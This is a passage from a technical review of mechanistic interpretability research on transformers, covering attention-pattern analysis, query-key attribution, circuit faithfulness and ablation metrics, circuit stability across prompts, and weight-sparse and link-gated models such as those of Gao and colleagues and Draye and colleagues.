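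Equal accuracy on short strings doesn't show that these models perform the same computation. They did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. In tests with a simplified first layer, the models that violated the balance condition most tended to do worst. A training penalty that encouraged balance improved accuracy on long strings. The measure of imbalance combines attention scores with values, so it can reveal differences that the attention pattern alone doesn't show.

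A clear attention pattern can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer model to copy its input, which requires no attention because each bracket in the input is already in the residual stream at its own position. The model copied with over 90 per cent accuracy. Its head seemed to attend only to closing brackets, which suggests that the model uses bracket structure, even though the task doesn't require it.

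A single weight matrix may not reveal what a transformer computes either. A third theorem by Wen and colleagues concerns a large transformer with random weights. With high probability, setting some of those weights to zero can make it closely approximate either of two quite different smaller models, with any one chosen matrix identical in both pruned versions. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and trained models may never look like this. Wen and colleagues say that circuit-level study of a particular model remains possible.

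### Uniform attention in a model of cells

Geneformer is a transformer that processes the genes active in a cell instead of words, and some biologists use its attention weights as a map of which genes regulate which. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory links, then replaced the attention patterns in the top five or ten with uniform attention.

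The intact model scored 0.704 at predicting which genes respond when experimenters suppress one gene, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.704 with five heads replaced and 0.703 with ten. Zeroing the top 50 heads made no significant difference either (0.701), while zeroing 20 random heads lowered the score to 0.697.

The outcome measure may be a poor test of what these heads do. The intact model's score of 0.704 is the same as the score for layer 13 attention weights on the same number of gene experiments, which suggests that the measure comes from those weights. That would explain why removing every head in layer 14, or the MLP blocks in layers 13 to 15, left the score exactly unchanged, since those parts act too late to affect attention in layer 13. Ablating the top-ranked heads did change the model's outputs, by 23 times as much as ablating random ones. The intact score is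 also weak, because ranking genes by how much their activity varies gives 0.881.

For language models, the study is mainly a warning against choosing heads because their patterns look meaningful. It changed only a few heads, in a model that takes a different kind of input. Kendiukhov also contrasts the result with language models in which particular heads have identifiable functions.

### Induction heads

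Researchers still use attention patterns to find certain heads, such as induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. If a 50-token passage appears twice in a row, an induction head attends 49 tokens back throughout the second copy. Few other mechanisms would produce such a regular pattern, so a researcher can pick out candidates among hundreds of heads from a single run.

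A head's attention pattern doesn't determine what the head writes. For instance, the four induction heads in the John and Mary circuit seem to pass on a position instead of predicting the next word.

Kamath and colleagues examined induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. It completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Their earlier maps of the model's features showed information about Sally moving from the first "Sally" to the end, but not why heads attended there. The method they published in July 2025, query-key attribution, answers this by splitting up the attention score. If the query position contains features $f_m$ with strengths $a_m$, and the key position contains features $g_n$ with strengths $b_n$, then

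$$\text{score} = \sum_{m,n} a_m b_n \, f_m^{\top} W_{QK}\, g_n + \text{bias and error terms},$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, so researchers can list the pairs that raised or lowered the score most.

The analysis found two steps. First, heads at "Sally" attended to the title in front of the name and copied information from "Aunt". Then, at the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the keys of the relevant heads. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". The values were intact, so the heads could still have copied the name if they had attended to it.

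This required intervening on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. They suspect that without this freezing, other heads start attending to "Sally" and compensate for the intervention.

### When a different pattern matters

In another case, different patterns did reflect different computations. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another group does so when they clash. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

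They tested this by strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in these heads' queries, leaving the word "yellow" in the question. The first group then attended less to "banana", the second attended more, and the model's answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head from either group could also flip the answer. The same heads also seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

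Query-key attribution explains attention scores but not the final weights, which softmax computes by normalising the scores across tokens. A head may therefore attend to one token partly because another has a low score, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. The method also depends on sparse autoencoders, whose errors can hide part of the computation. In one multiple-choice example, these errors prevented the researchers from tracing how the model recognised the correct answer.

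Franco and Crovella split attention scores without training an autoencoder. They apply singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of simple terms, to each head's combined query-key matrix, which gives 64 terms per score in GPT-2 small. They then discard the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less and keep the rest as the signal. If the terms were 5, 3, 0.4, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.4, the last four would add up to −0.1, leaving 5 and 3. On John and Mary sentences, 20 or fewer terms usually remained, and often only two or three. They can then check which earlier heads wrote along the directions of the remaining terms.

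That rule considers one token at a time. Later, Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, used the gap between a token's score and the average score of the other tokens, which partly accounts for competition between tokens. They looked for the smallest set of earlier components, and the fewest directions, without which the head would not have attended to that token. Removing these signals barely changed the residual stream vectors but affected the model's performance. Some of the signals control attention sinks.

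### From a pattern to an experiment

In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) recommend using attention patterns to form hypotheses and interventions to test them. A pattern can suggest where a head reads. It can also rule out some hypotheses, since a token that gets almost no attention can add almost nothing through that head unless its value vector is very large. Contribution weights and LOCOS can rule out more because they include what the head writes.

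Readable attention patterns are an unreliable guide to which heads matter most. Wen and colleagues compare two earlier studies. In one, researchers disabled heads one at a time and found that the most important head in a layer usually had no readable pattern. In the other, researchers pruned many heads together while continuing to train the model, and most of the surviving heads had recognisable roles. Because the continued training let the model adapt to the pruning, those heads may have had different roles beforehand.

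Testing whether it matters where a head attends requires an intervention, such as patching its attention pattern while keeping its values fixed. If the model's answer doesn't change, the head may be irrelevant, its values may be nearly the same at every position, or other heads may have compensated.

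## How can one tell whether a circuit is the model's real mechanism?

A circuit can reproduce a model's answers without being the mechanism that produces them. Search algorithms keep the edges that score well, so a good score on similar prompts with the same ablation may only show that the search worked. Since 2024, researchers have also been testing the scores themselves, and most of the problems they found have at least a partial remedy.

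### What the usual score leaves out

Most studies report some version of normalised faithfulness,

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

where $m$ is usually the logit difference. This is the score behind Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, with $m_{\text{corrupted}}$ as the value for the empty circuit. The 87 per cent that Wang and colleagues reported does not subtract the corrupted baseline, so it isn't directly comparable.

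A circuit can score near 100 per cent on average and still have large errors on single prompts. For example, a circuit that recovers 180 per cent of the difference on one prompt and 20 per cent on another averages 100 per cent. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the John and Mary circuit matches GPT-2 small on average but not on many individual prompts. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent.

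*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) argues that such extremes are mostly harmless. They tend to occur where changing the prompt has little effect on the full model's score, which makes the denominator small. If the model's two scores differ by only 0.01 and the circuit's differ by 1, faithfulness is 10,000 per cent, although the circuit is off by only about one logit. This explains the outliers well, but it accounts less convincingly for the wide spread among ordinary prompts.

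A circuit can also match the model's answers without using the same mechanism. Suppose the model answers 95 of 100 prompts correctly. A circuit that always answers correctly agrees with the model 95 per cent of the time but reproduces none of its five mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore measures agreement separately on the prompts that the model gets right and wrong. The mistakes are a useful test because fewer mechanisms will produce the same wrong answer than the correct one.

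### One circuit, many scores

The replacement value is only one of six choices that Miller and colleagues identify in an ablation experiment. Researchers also decide:

- how finely to divide the model, for instance into heads or single neurons
- whether to replace whole components, single edges or complete paths
- whether to intervene at every token or only at the positions the circuit specifies
- whether to remove information from a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
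- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

Wang and colleagues described the John and Mary circuit as a set of edges, but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating the heads outside a circuit leaves every connection between the remaining heads in place, including those that aren't part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the edges outside the circuit, the scores rose substantially. With edge ablation at the circuit's own token positions, the median score was well over 100 per cent. This is worrying because that version of the test most closely matches the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it.

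Ablating at every token position lowered the score. Using values from other prompts instead of averages also lowered it, although that effect was statistically clear only for whole heads. Scores rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the averages, and were higher for sentences in which the repeated name comes first.

The docstring circuit, which completes the documentation of a Python function in a small four-layer model, showed similar problems. Its discoverers had tested it by replacing whole heads with values from another prompt. Under edge ablation, the circuit scored much better with average values than with values from another prompt. Miller and colleagues conclude that if the discoverers had ablated edges, they might have trusted their circuit much more or much less, depending on the replacement values. The circuit also scored low when the ablation kept it only at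 its specified token positions, so computation at other positions is probably important.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Their clearest example is ACDC's failure on two tiny compiled transformers unless it ablated edges by setting them to zero. In one of these models, an edge carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every prompt. Zeroing the edge destroys this information, but replacing its value with that from another prompt changes nothing, so the circuit needs the edge only under zeroing. The supposedly correct circuits had been defined using zeros. When Miller and colleagues worked out which edges each model needs under replacement from other prompts, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered the circuits perfectly.

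Researchers should choose an ablation that fits their claim and report which one they used. They should test a circuit made of edges with edge ablation. For the John and Mary task, zero ablation suits a claim about everything that makes the model output a name, while mean ablation suits a claim about how it chooses between two names.

### Strict tests and random circuits

A faithfulness of 0.87 means little without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore turned three ideals into statistical tests:

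- **Equivalence:** On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to have the higher score. The test allows the circuit to win between 40 and 60 per cent of the time.
- **Independence:** With the circuit removed, the score of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** Removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To obtain irrelevant edges for comparison, they add random paths to the circuit and then remove one of the added edges.

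They tested six circuits. The two from compiled transformers behaved as ideal circuits should. Of the four found in trained models, an induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and the docstring circuit passed only minimality. The John and Mary circuit and the hand-traced circuit for year ranges failed all three tests. About 20 per cent of the edges in the John and Mary circuit, and about half of those in the year-range circuit, could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

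These failures are weaker evidence against the circuits than they seem. A circuit that recovered 99 per cent of the logit difference on every prompt would fail the equivalence test, because it would always score slightly below the model. The minimality test removes one edge while the rest of the circuit stays in place, so a backup can appear unnecessary. Shi and colleagues also did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference, so a pass may partly reflect a lack of statistical power.

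The comparisons with random circuits are more favourable to the published ones. The John-and-Mary circuit and the year-range circuit were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90 per cent as large as the whole model. The other two were more faithful than random circuits 30 per cent as large as the model. Removing any of the four also did significantly more damage than removing random edges from outside the circuit.

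However, the damage from removing a circuit was a poor measure of the circuit's quality. When the replacement values came from matched prompts, removing either the John and Mary circuit or the year-range circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. This did not happen when the replacement values were zeros.

Random controls are easy to add. The *CircuitKIT* library compares a circuit to random subgraphs of the same size and to the edges with the largest weights. But random edges often fail to form a working path from input to output, so beating them is only weak evidence that the circuit is the model's real mechanism.

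### When the worse circuit scores higher

Better search helps little if the score doesn't rank the better of two circuits higher. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using pairs of circuits of the same size because a larger circuit would normally preserve more of the model's behaviour.

They gave each circuit two scores. Faithfulness $F$ measures how close its predictions are to the full model's on 100 prompts, using KL divergence. Behavioural agreement $Q$ is the share of cases on 100 other prompts in which its answer matches the model's, including the model's mistakes. For year ranges, $Q$ instead measures how often the circuit predicts a later year. The circuit with the lower $Q$ counts as the worse one, $W$, and the other as the better one, $B$. A pair is misranked if

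$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B).$$

To rule out the search algorithm as the cause, Geng and colleagues first built candidate circuits by swapping some parts of a published circuit for parts outside it. When the replacement values came from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 4.4 to 7.8 per cent of pairs, depending on the task. When the values were zeros, it misranked 53.4 per cent of the year-range pairs, about as many as choosing at random would, and the circuit it favoured was worse by 25.5 percentage points on average.

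They then compared circuits from four search methods on four tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had traced by hand. Edge-SP, the only method not yet described, uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep.

| Search method | Pairs misranked with values from other prompts | Average loss in $Q$ when misranked | Pairs misranked with averages | Pairs misranked with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
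| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The losses in the third column are small, about one or two prompts in a hundred. The comparison set no minimum gap in $Q$, so some of these reversals may be sampling noise. But changing the score didn't remove the problem. KL divergence, the logit difference and the difference in probability all favoured the worse circuit in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons across the three kinds of replacement. In 144 of those, the loss was at least five points.

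$Q$ has a weakness too, because computing it also requires replacing the signals outside the circuit with values from other prompts, so "worse" means worse under that replacement. In the first results column, $F$ and $Q$ use the same kind of replacement, so their disagreement must come from something else, such as the different prompts or the difference between matching all the predictions and matching only the top answer. In the last two columns, the replacement differs too, and part of the increase may reflect the choice of measure.

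Models with known mechanisms provide a stronger check. InterpBench (Gupta and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of small, partly synthetic transformers whose circuits are known in advance. Geng and colleagues used ten of them. In one model, zero ablation gave an edited circuit a higher score than the known mechanism in 71.7 per cent of comparisons. The edited circuits that scored higher were in fact worse by 61 points on average, a gap too large to be sampling noise.

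The same models show that $Q$ can't identify the mechanism either. In all ten, the circuits that EAP-IG found matched the model's answers at least as often, on average, as the known mechanism did. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the outputs without being the real mechanism. Ordinary language models are more complex than those in InterpBench, and misranking was more common in them, so success on InterpBench doesn't guarantee success on ordinary models.

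Geng and colleagues think misranking occurs because ablation changes the conditions in which the circuit works. The retained parts now receive artificial signals from outside the circuit. One circuit may perform better with these signals than another even if it is less like the original model. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs with a loss of at least 0.5 points in $Q$ whose reversal also appeared on held-out prompts. They restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded edges and checked whether the better circuit then scored higher.

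This reversed the ranking in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 in which the replacement values came from other prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of excluded edges was enough, typically the edges into a single component. The search tried up to 50 random selections per pair, so one could succeed by chance, but a successful selection also had to work on the held-out prompts. The experiment shows that signals outside the circuit can determine which circuit scores higher. It doesn't provide a corrected score, because the restored signals may give a circuit information that it couldn't have computed itself.

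There is no complete fix yet. A sensible precaution is to compare circuits on held-out prompts using several kinds of activation replacement, and to distrust a ranking that holds under only one of them.

### Different edges, same computation

If a circuit is a property of the model, a new sample of prompts should produce roughly the same edges. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with 100 edges each and 72 in common have an index of 72/128 = 0.56.

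The measured result was about the same, with an average index of 0.561 for circuits from resampled versions of the same dataset across three models and three tasks. This instability arises partly because an edge's importance varies between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often about half its mean. The standard deviation of EAP's estimates often exceeded their mean.

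Many of these circuits also matched the model's answers poorly. On average, the circuits from resampled data gave a different answer from the model on 44 per cent of prompts. In one Llama model, circuits for the John and Mary task had only 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts. The instability of such circuits is weak evidence about circuits that match the model well. Still, Méloux and colleagues are right that researchers should report how much a circuit changes when they resample the prompts.

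Better estimates reduce some of the variation. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient, which is inaccurate if the activation moves unevenly. Wu and colleagues instead multiply each step of the change by the gradient at that step:

$$\sum_k \left(a^{k+1} - a^k\right) \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{k} .$$

Suppose an activation rises by 3 while the gradient is 2, then by 1 while the gradient is 0. The effect is 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6, but EAP-IG multiplies the total rise by the average gradient and gets 4 × 1 = 4. CEAP instead multiplies each rise by its own gradient and adds the results. In tests on four models, the circuits CEAP found in different samples overlapped as much as EAP-IG's or more, and were similarly faithful.

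Variation in wording is a harder problem. Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits clustered by sentence template. In GPT-2 small, templates for choosing a singular or plural verb fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. They doubt that anyone can find a single circuit that covers every possible wording of a task.

But two circuits with different edges may still compute the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models a copying task in which the model should predict D after "A B C D … A B C". They drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a mixture, and ran ACDC three times for each condition and model, which gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard index of only 0.385, compared with 0.366 for two from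 different bands.

The circuits were mostly interchangeable. They kept 99 to 102 per cent of their original accuracy, averaged by model, when tested on a different sample from the same band. Edges found in only one band's circuits achieved nothing alone, but adding them to the edges shared by all bands improved performance on the other bands almost as much as on their own band (97 per cent as much in the largest model). In models with more than 70 million weights, the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions were enough to reach nearly the full circuits' accuracy.

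Two circuits can be equally accurate but compute the answer in different ways, so Makou and colleagues also swapped internal vectors between frequency bands. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the swapped-in vector at least 94 per cent of the time. They also trained small transformers to use two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorized answer, and confirmed that their tests could detect the difference. Together, these results are good evidence that the copying circuits share a mechanism. Whether this holds across different sentence templates is still open, and running one template's circuit on another template's prompts would help show whether it does.

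One practical lesson is to run the search several times and keep the edges that most runs select, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points. Another is to test only the edges in the circuit, because extra edges can raise accuracy. In the largest model, Makou and colleagues kept all the outgoing edges of every component that sends at least one of the shared edges, and accuracy was 85 points higher than with the shared edges alone.

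### Circuits that fit every task

A circuit can be stable and important without being specific to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched five models with two to four billion weights for circuits for six tasks, including addition, the John and Mary task and school science questions. For each prompt, they selected the highest-scoring tenth of all heads and MLP blocks. A task's circuit was every component selected for at least half of its prompts.

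As a control, they removed random sets with the same number of heads and MLP blocks as each task's circuit. Removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random set for all but one of the six tasks, Boolean logic. But removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With RelP, the gap was 5.4 points.

The circuits were similar because they contained mostly the same MLP blocks. In the two Gemma-2 models, MLP blocks made up 93.5 and 98.5 per cent of the EAP-IG circuits. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more (Jaccard index 0.56) than EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task (0.23), so the choice of search method affected the list of components more than the choice of task did.

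The best reply is that a whole MLP block is too coarse a unit, because it contains thousands of neurons and different tasks may use different ones. Li and Subramani found that circuits of single neurons were much more specific: removing a task's own neurons hurt that task far more than removing another task's. But these circuits varied widely from prompt to prompt, and the neurons that recurred across prompts made up only about 4 per cent of a typical prompt's circuit. The study also compared only components, not the edges between them, so two tasks may use the same MLP blocks but connect them differently. Wang and colleagues' circuit avoids the issue only because it lists no MLP blocks.

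Matched random controls therefore need a companion: removing the circuit of another task that the model can do.

### Testing what a part is supposed to do

Researchers often not only list a circuit's parts but also say what each part does, which requires a different kind of test. Miller and colleagues describe one called causal scrubbing, which randomly replaces a part's output with values that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. For example, if a component detects even numbers, swapping in its output from another prompt with an even number should leave the model's answer unchanged. The full method treats every path through the model separately, which is usually impractical because there are too many paths.

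Random replacements can also miss the worst cases, as random sets of heads did in Wang and colleagues' completeness test. It therefore helps to search for difficult prompts. Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in which the John and Mary circuit failed systematically on some ordinary inputs.

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asked whether a head carries a computation that would work in another prompt. The study used three models with seven to eight billion weights and simple questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. It separates four kinds of evidence:

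1. Removing the head harms one kind of question more than the others.
2. A simple classifier can read the task from the head's output.
3. After ablation, restoring the head's original output repairs the damage.
4. Moving the output into a prompt that asks for a different computation makes the model switch to the original one.

In the Qwen model, one head passed the first three tests for questions about time, and restoring its output on the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage. When Quirke moved its output from an addition question to a subtraction question, the addition answer became about 3.4 times as likely. But that answer became about 3.8 times as likely when the source prompt also asked for subtraction, so the patch had disturbed the model generally rather than transferred addition. Quirke lists eight heads or groups of heads that passed the first three tests, and none passed the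 fourth.

This doesn't show that the heads play no part in the computation. The target prompt still contains an instruction to subtract, which other components can read, and a head may carry only part of the information. Quirke ran the full test on roughly eight of the fifteen combinations of model and question type. Quirke also checked whether the method could detect a transferable signal. Adding a known task vector raised success from 27 to 80 per cent when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt named the opposite task. So the method can miss a signal that has to override an instruction.

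Some claims about heads do pass this kind of test. For example, Wang and colleagues patched in the position and name signals of the S-inhibition heads from altered sentences and saw the expected effects. They patched the heads as a group and claimed only that the heads carry a signal about which name to avoid, a weaker claim than saying that a single head performs an operation.

### What each test licenses one to claim

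| Result | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| High faithfulness on held-out prompts | These edges are enough to reproduce the output under this ablation | Whether the intact model relies on them |
| The same ranking under several ablations | The preference for this circuit isn't peculiar to one replacement | Whether a circuit that nobody tested is better |
| More damage than from removing matched random parts | The parts matter for the task | What they do, and whether they matter equally for other tasks |
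| More damage to this task than to others | The parts are partly specific to the task | Whether they are the only route to the answer |
| Similar edges from new samples of prompts | The circuit doesn't depend on one sample | Whether every search would make the same error |
| Different circuits work on one another's prompts | Their differing edges aren't evidence of different mechanisms | Whether they compute the answer in the same way |
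| Restoring a part's output repairs its removal | The output contains something this prompt needs | What that something is |
| Moving the output to another prompt has the predicted effect, beyond matched controls | The part carries the proposed information | Which other parts carry it too |
| The method recovers known circuits | The method can work | Whether it works in ordinary language models |

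The evidence on the John and Mary circuit supports the claim that GPT-2 small detects the repeated name and shifts the attention of its name-copying heads away from it, but doesn't show that the list of 26 heads is complete or the only correct one.

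## Can training make circuits small enough to read?

Even after researchers find a circuit in an ordinary model, its parts are hard to read. A single attention head in GPT-2 small has almost 200,000 weights, and the John and Mary circuit has 26 heads. Since late 2025, several groups have tried training models so that each task uses fewer parts. The usual methods find much smaller circuits in these models, and researchers have followed a few of them weight by weight. But a small circuit can still misrepresent the model it came from, and a circuit in a retrained model may not describe the original model.

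### Forcing most weights to zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained their weight-sparse Python models from scratch. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then reduced the number over the first half of training until about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero still gets an update at the next step, and it returns if that update is large enough.

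Sparsity is meant to stop the model from spreading one concept over many places. A neuron with only a few nonzero weights can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream (a channel is one of the numbers in the stream's vector). The researchers also allowed only about one in four values inside the layers to be nonzero at a time.

They then wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible next tokens. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Another is to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines whether `.add` or `+=` should follow its name. For each task they learned an on-off mask for every node, leaving the weights alone and minimizing

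$$\text{task loss} + k \times (\text{number of nodes kept}) .$$

A node that is off stays at its average value over the training text. The target loss was 0.15, which means the right token typically gets a probability of about 86 per cent.

At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model that was equally good at predicting code. Ablating only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, which is evidence that the circuit was also necessary. Zeroing more weights made circuits smaller but the model less capable. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both circuit size and capability.

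### A circuit with nine edges

The quotation-mark circuit is small enough to describe completely. The string in each prompt opens with `("` or `('`, each of which the model reads as one token.

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron is positive for both tokens, so it detects an opening quotation mark. Another is positive for `("` and negative for `('`, so it records the type.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. Its query at the last token is roughly constant, so it attends to the opening quotation mark.
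3. The head's output is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, and this raises the score of the matching closing token.

The head attends to the same place for both kinds of mark, so only its value shows which answer it supports.

The two neurons, the key channel and the value channel have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues therefore hope researchers could find such circuits by following the weights, without choosing a task first. They are less hopeful about their other two examples. The circuit for tracking a variable's type uses two heads. The first copies the variable's name to the token where the program sets its value, and the second uses that name as a key to find the value later. These parts have 100 edges to the rest of the network.

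### A bracket counter that fails on long lists

In the third example, the model has to close a flat list with `]` and a nested list with `]]`, so its output must depend on the nesting depth.

1. The embedding of `[` writes to three channels, which mark the token as an open bracket.
2. A head in layer 2 attends equally to every token so far. It therefore writes the average of the open-bracket signal, which stands in for depth.
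3. A head in layer 4 uses that average as its query. If the average is low, nearly all the head's attention goes to a built-in sink, an extra term in the softmax that contributes no value. If it is high, the head attends to real tokens and raises the score of `]]`.

Wen and colleagues had proved that uniform attention can solve a bracket task. Here, a trained model learned to use uniform attention without anyone fixing the attention pattern.

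The signal is roughly

$$\text{depth signal} \approx \frac{\text{number of open brackets}}{\text{number of tokens}},$$

which suggests how to fool the model. After 20 tokens, a flat list with one open bracket gives 0.05 and a nested list with two gives 0.10. But after 40 tokens the nested list also gives 0.05, so the model should mistake it for a flat one. Gao and colleagues tested long nested lists on the complete model, without pruning, and it did close them with `]`. The errors followed the strength of the depth signal. They also made the model close a flat list with `]]` by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before it.

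The circuit predicted mistakes the whole model made on inputs not used in the pruning, which is better evidence than a high faithfulness score. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. That is suggestive, but they could have failed for another reason.

The diagram of this circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, partly because the researchers simplified it by hand, removing parts that seemed redundant and rescaling two values to compensate. The six channels in their description have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the attention channels and neurons they left out have another 1,217. The researchers chose the three examples because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

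### Cost, and bridges to ordinary models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and the scattered nonzero weights of a sparse model don't form such blocks. An H100, a processor common in AI data centres, performs about 989 trillion operations per second in the units built for multiplying blocks and about 60 trillion in the rest. Gao and colleagues think better software could reduce the extra computation but never eliminate it. They also haven't managed to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

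They therefore tried using a sparse model to study an existing dense one. They trained the two side by side, with a bridge before each attention layer and MLP block. A bridge has an encoder $f_i$, which translates the dense model's residual stream $h_i^{d}$ into the sparse model's $h_i^{s}$, and a decoder $g_i$, which translates back. Training reduces the translation error,

$$\sum_i \text{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^{d}),\, h_i^{s}\big) + \text{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^{s}),\, h_i^{d}\big),$$

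where NMSE is the mean squared error relative to the size of the target. It also includes mixed runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. Their predictions should match the dense model's.

To test the bridges, the researchers gave both models a string with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they calculated how one channel would have to change to represent a single mark, then used a bridge to translate that change for the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The sparse model can therefore help researchers find directions that matter in the dense one, but two successful edits don't show that both models compute the answer in the same way. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary and suggest training bridged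 models on one narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, to reduce computation.

### Closing token links in a trained model

Draye and colleagues avoid most of this cost by starting from a trained model. They leave its weights dense and gate its token links instead. With a gate $g_{ij}$ on each link, a head's output becomes

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} g_{ij}\, a_{ij}\, \tilde v_j , \qquad P(g_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j) .$$

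Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and a closed gate is exactly 0. The remaining weights aren't rescaled to add up to 1, so a head with all its gates closed writes nothing. With this way to turn heads off, attention sinks shrink. In the original GPT-2, attention to the first token stays high through the later layers, but in the sparse version it drops sharply after layer 2 and is close to zero from layer 5 onwards.

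Training closes as many gates as it can without letting prediction error exceed a target $\tau$:

$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\; \min_{\theta}\; \Big[\, \text{expected open gates} + \lambda\,(\text{prediction error} - \tau) \Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. While the error is above the target, $\lambda$ rises and training concentrates on prediction. Once the error is below the target, $\lambda$ falls and more gates close. The target for OLMo-7B was 2.29, slightly worse than its original 2.25. The runs took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo on a single H100.

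In a small model trained to add two-digit numbers, ordinary attention spreads information about each digit over all the positions. With the penalty on links, each digit of the answer first attends to the two digits it depends on, then to the carried digit if there is one.

In a copying task, GPT-2 reads a string of letters, then the same string without its last letter, which it has to predict. Recovering 90 per cent of the logit difference took 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one, and those 9 had clear induction patterns. On other tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. The researchers tried zero and mean ablation on each model and reported whichever gave the smaller circuits, so these ratios may compare results from different ablations.

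The nine heads explain how the sparse GPT-2 copies, but the original may do it differently. Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in both versions on the John and Mary and year-range tasks, and found that 40 to 50 per cent were the same. Within the same head, the sparse model's open links overlapped by only 5 to 10 per cent with the original's strongest links, against 2 to 5 per cent for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues expected this, because they want the model to reorganize its computation. Anyone who plans to use the sparse model can study its circuits directly, but those circuits are only hypotheses about the original until they are tested there.

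The training texts were also short, at 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo, although OLMo can take 2,048. At 64 tokens, GPT-2 kept 0.22 per cent of its links, or fewer than ten per head on average. In a preliminary experiment with texts of up to 8,192 tokens, a Llama model with one billion weights kept about 0.4 per cent of its links, close to OLMo's 0.44. On two tests of finding a detail in a long text, it scored 0.919 and 0.922, while a dense version scored 0.918 and 0.925. So sparse attention can work on longer texts, but this experiment didn't measure whether the circuits stay small.

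### Shrinking the circuit for one task

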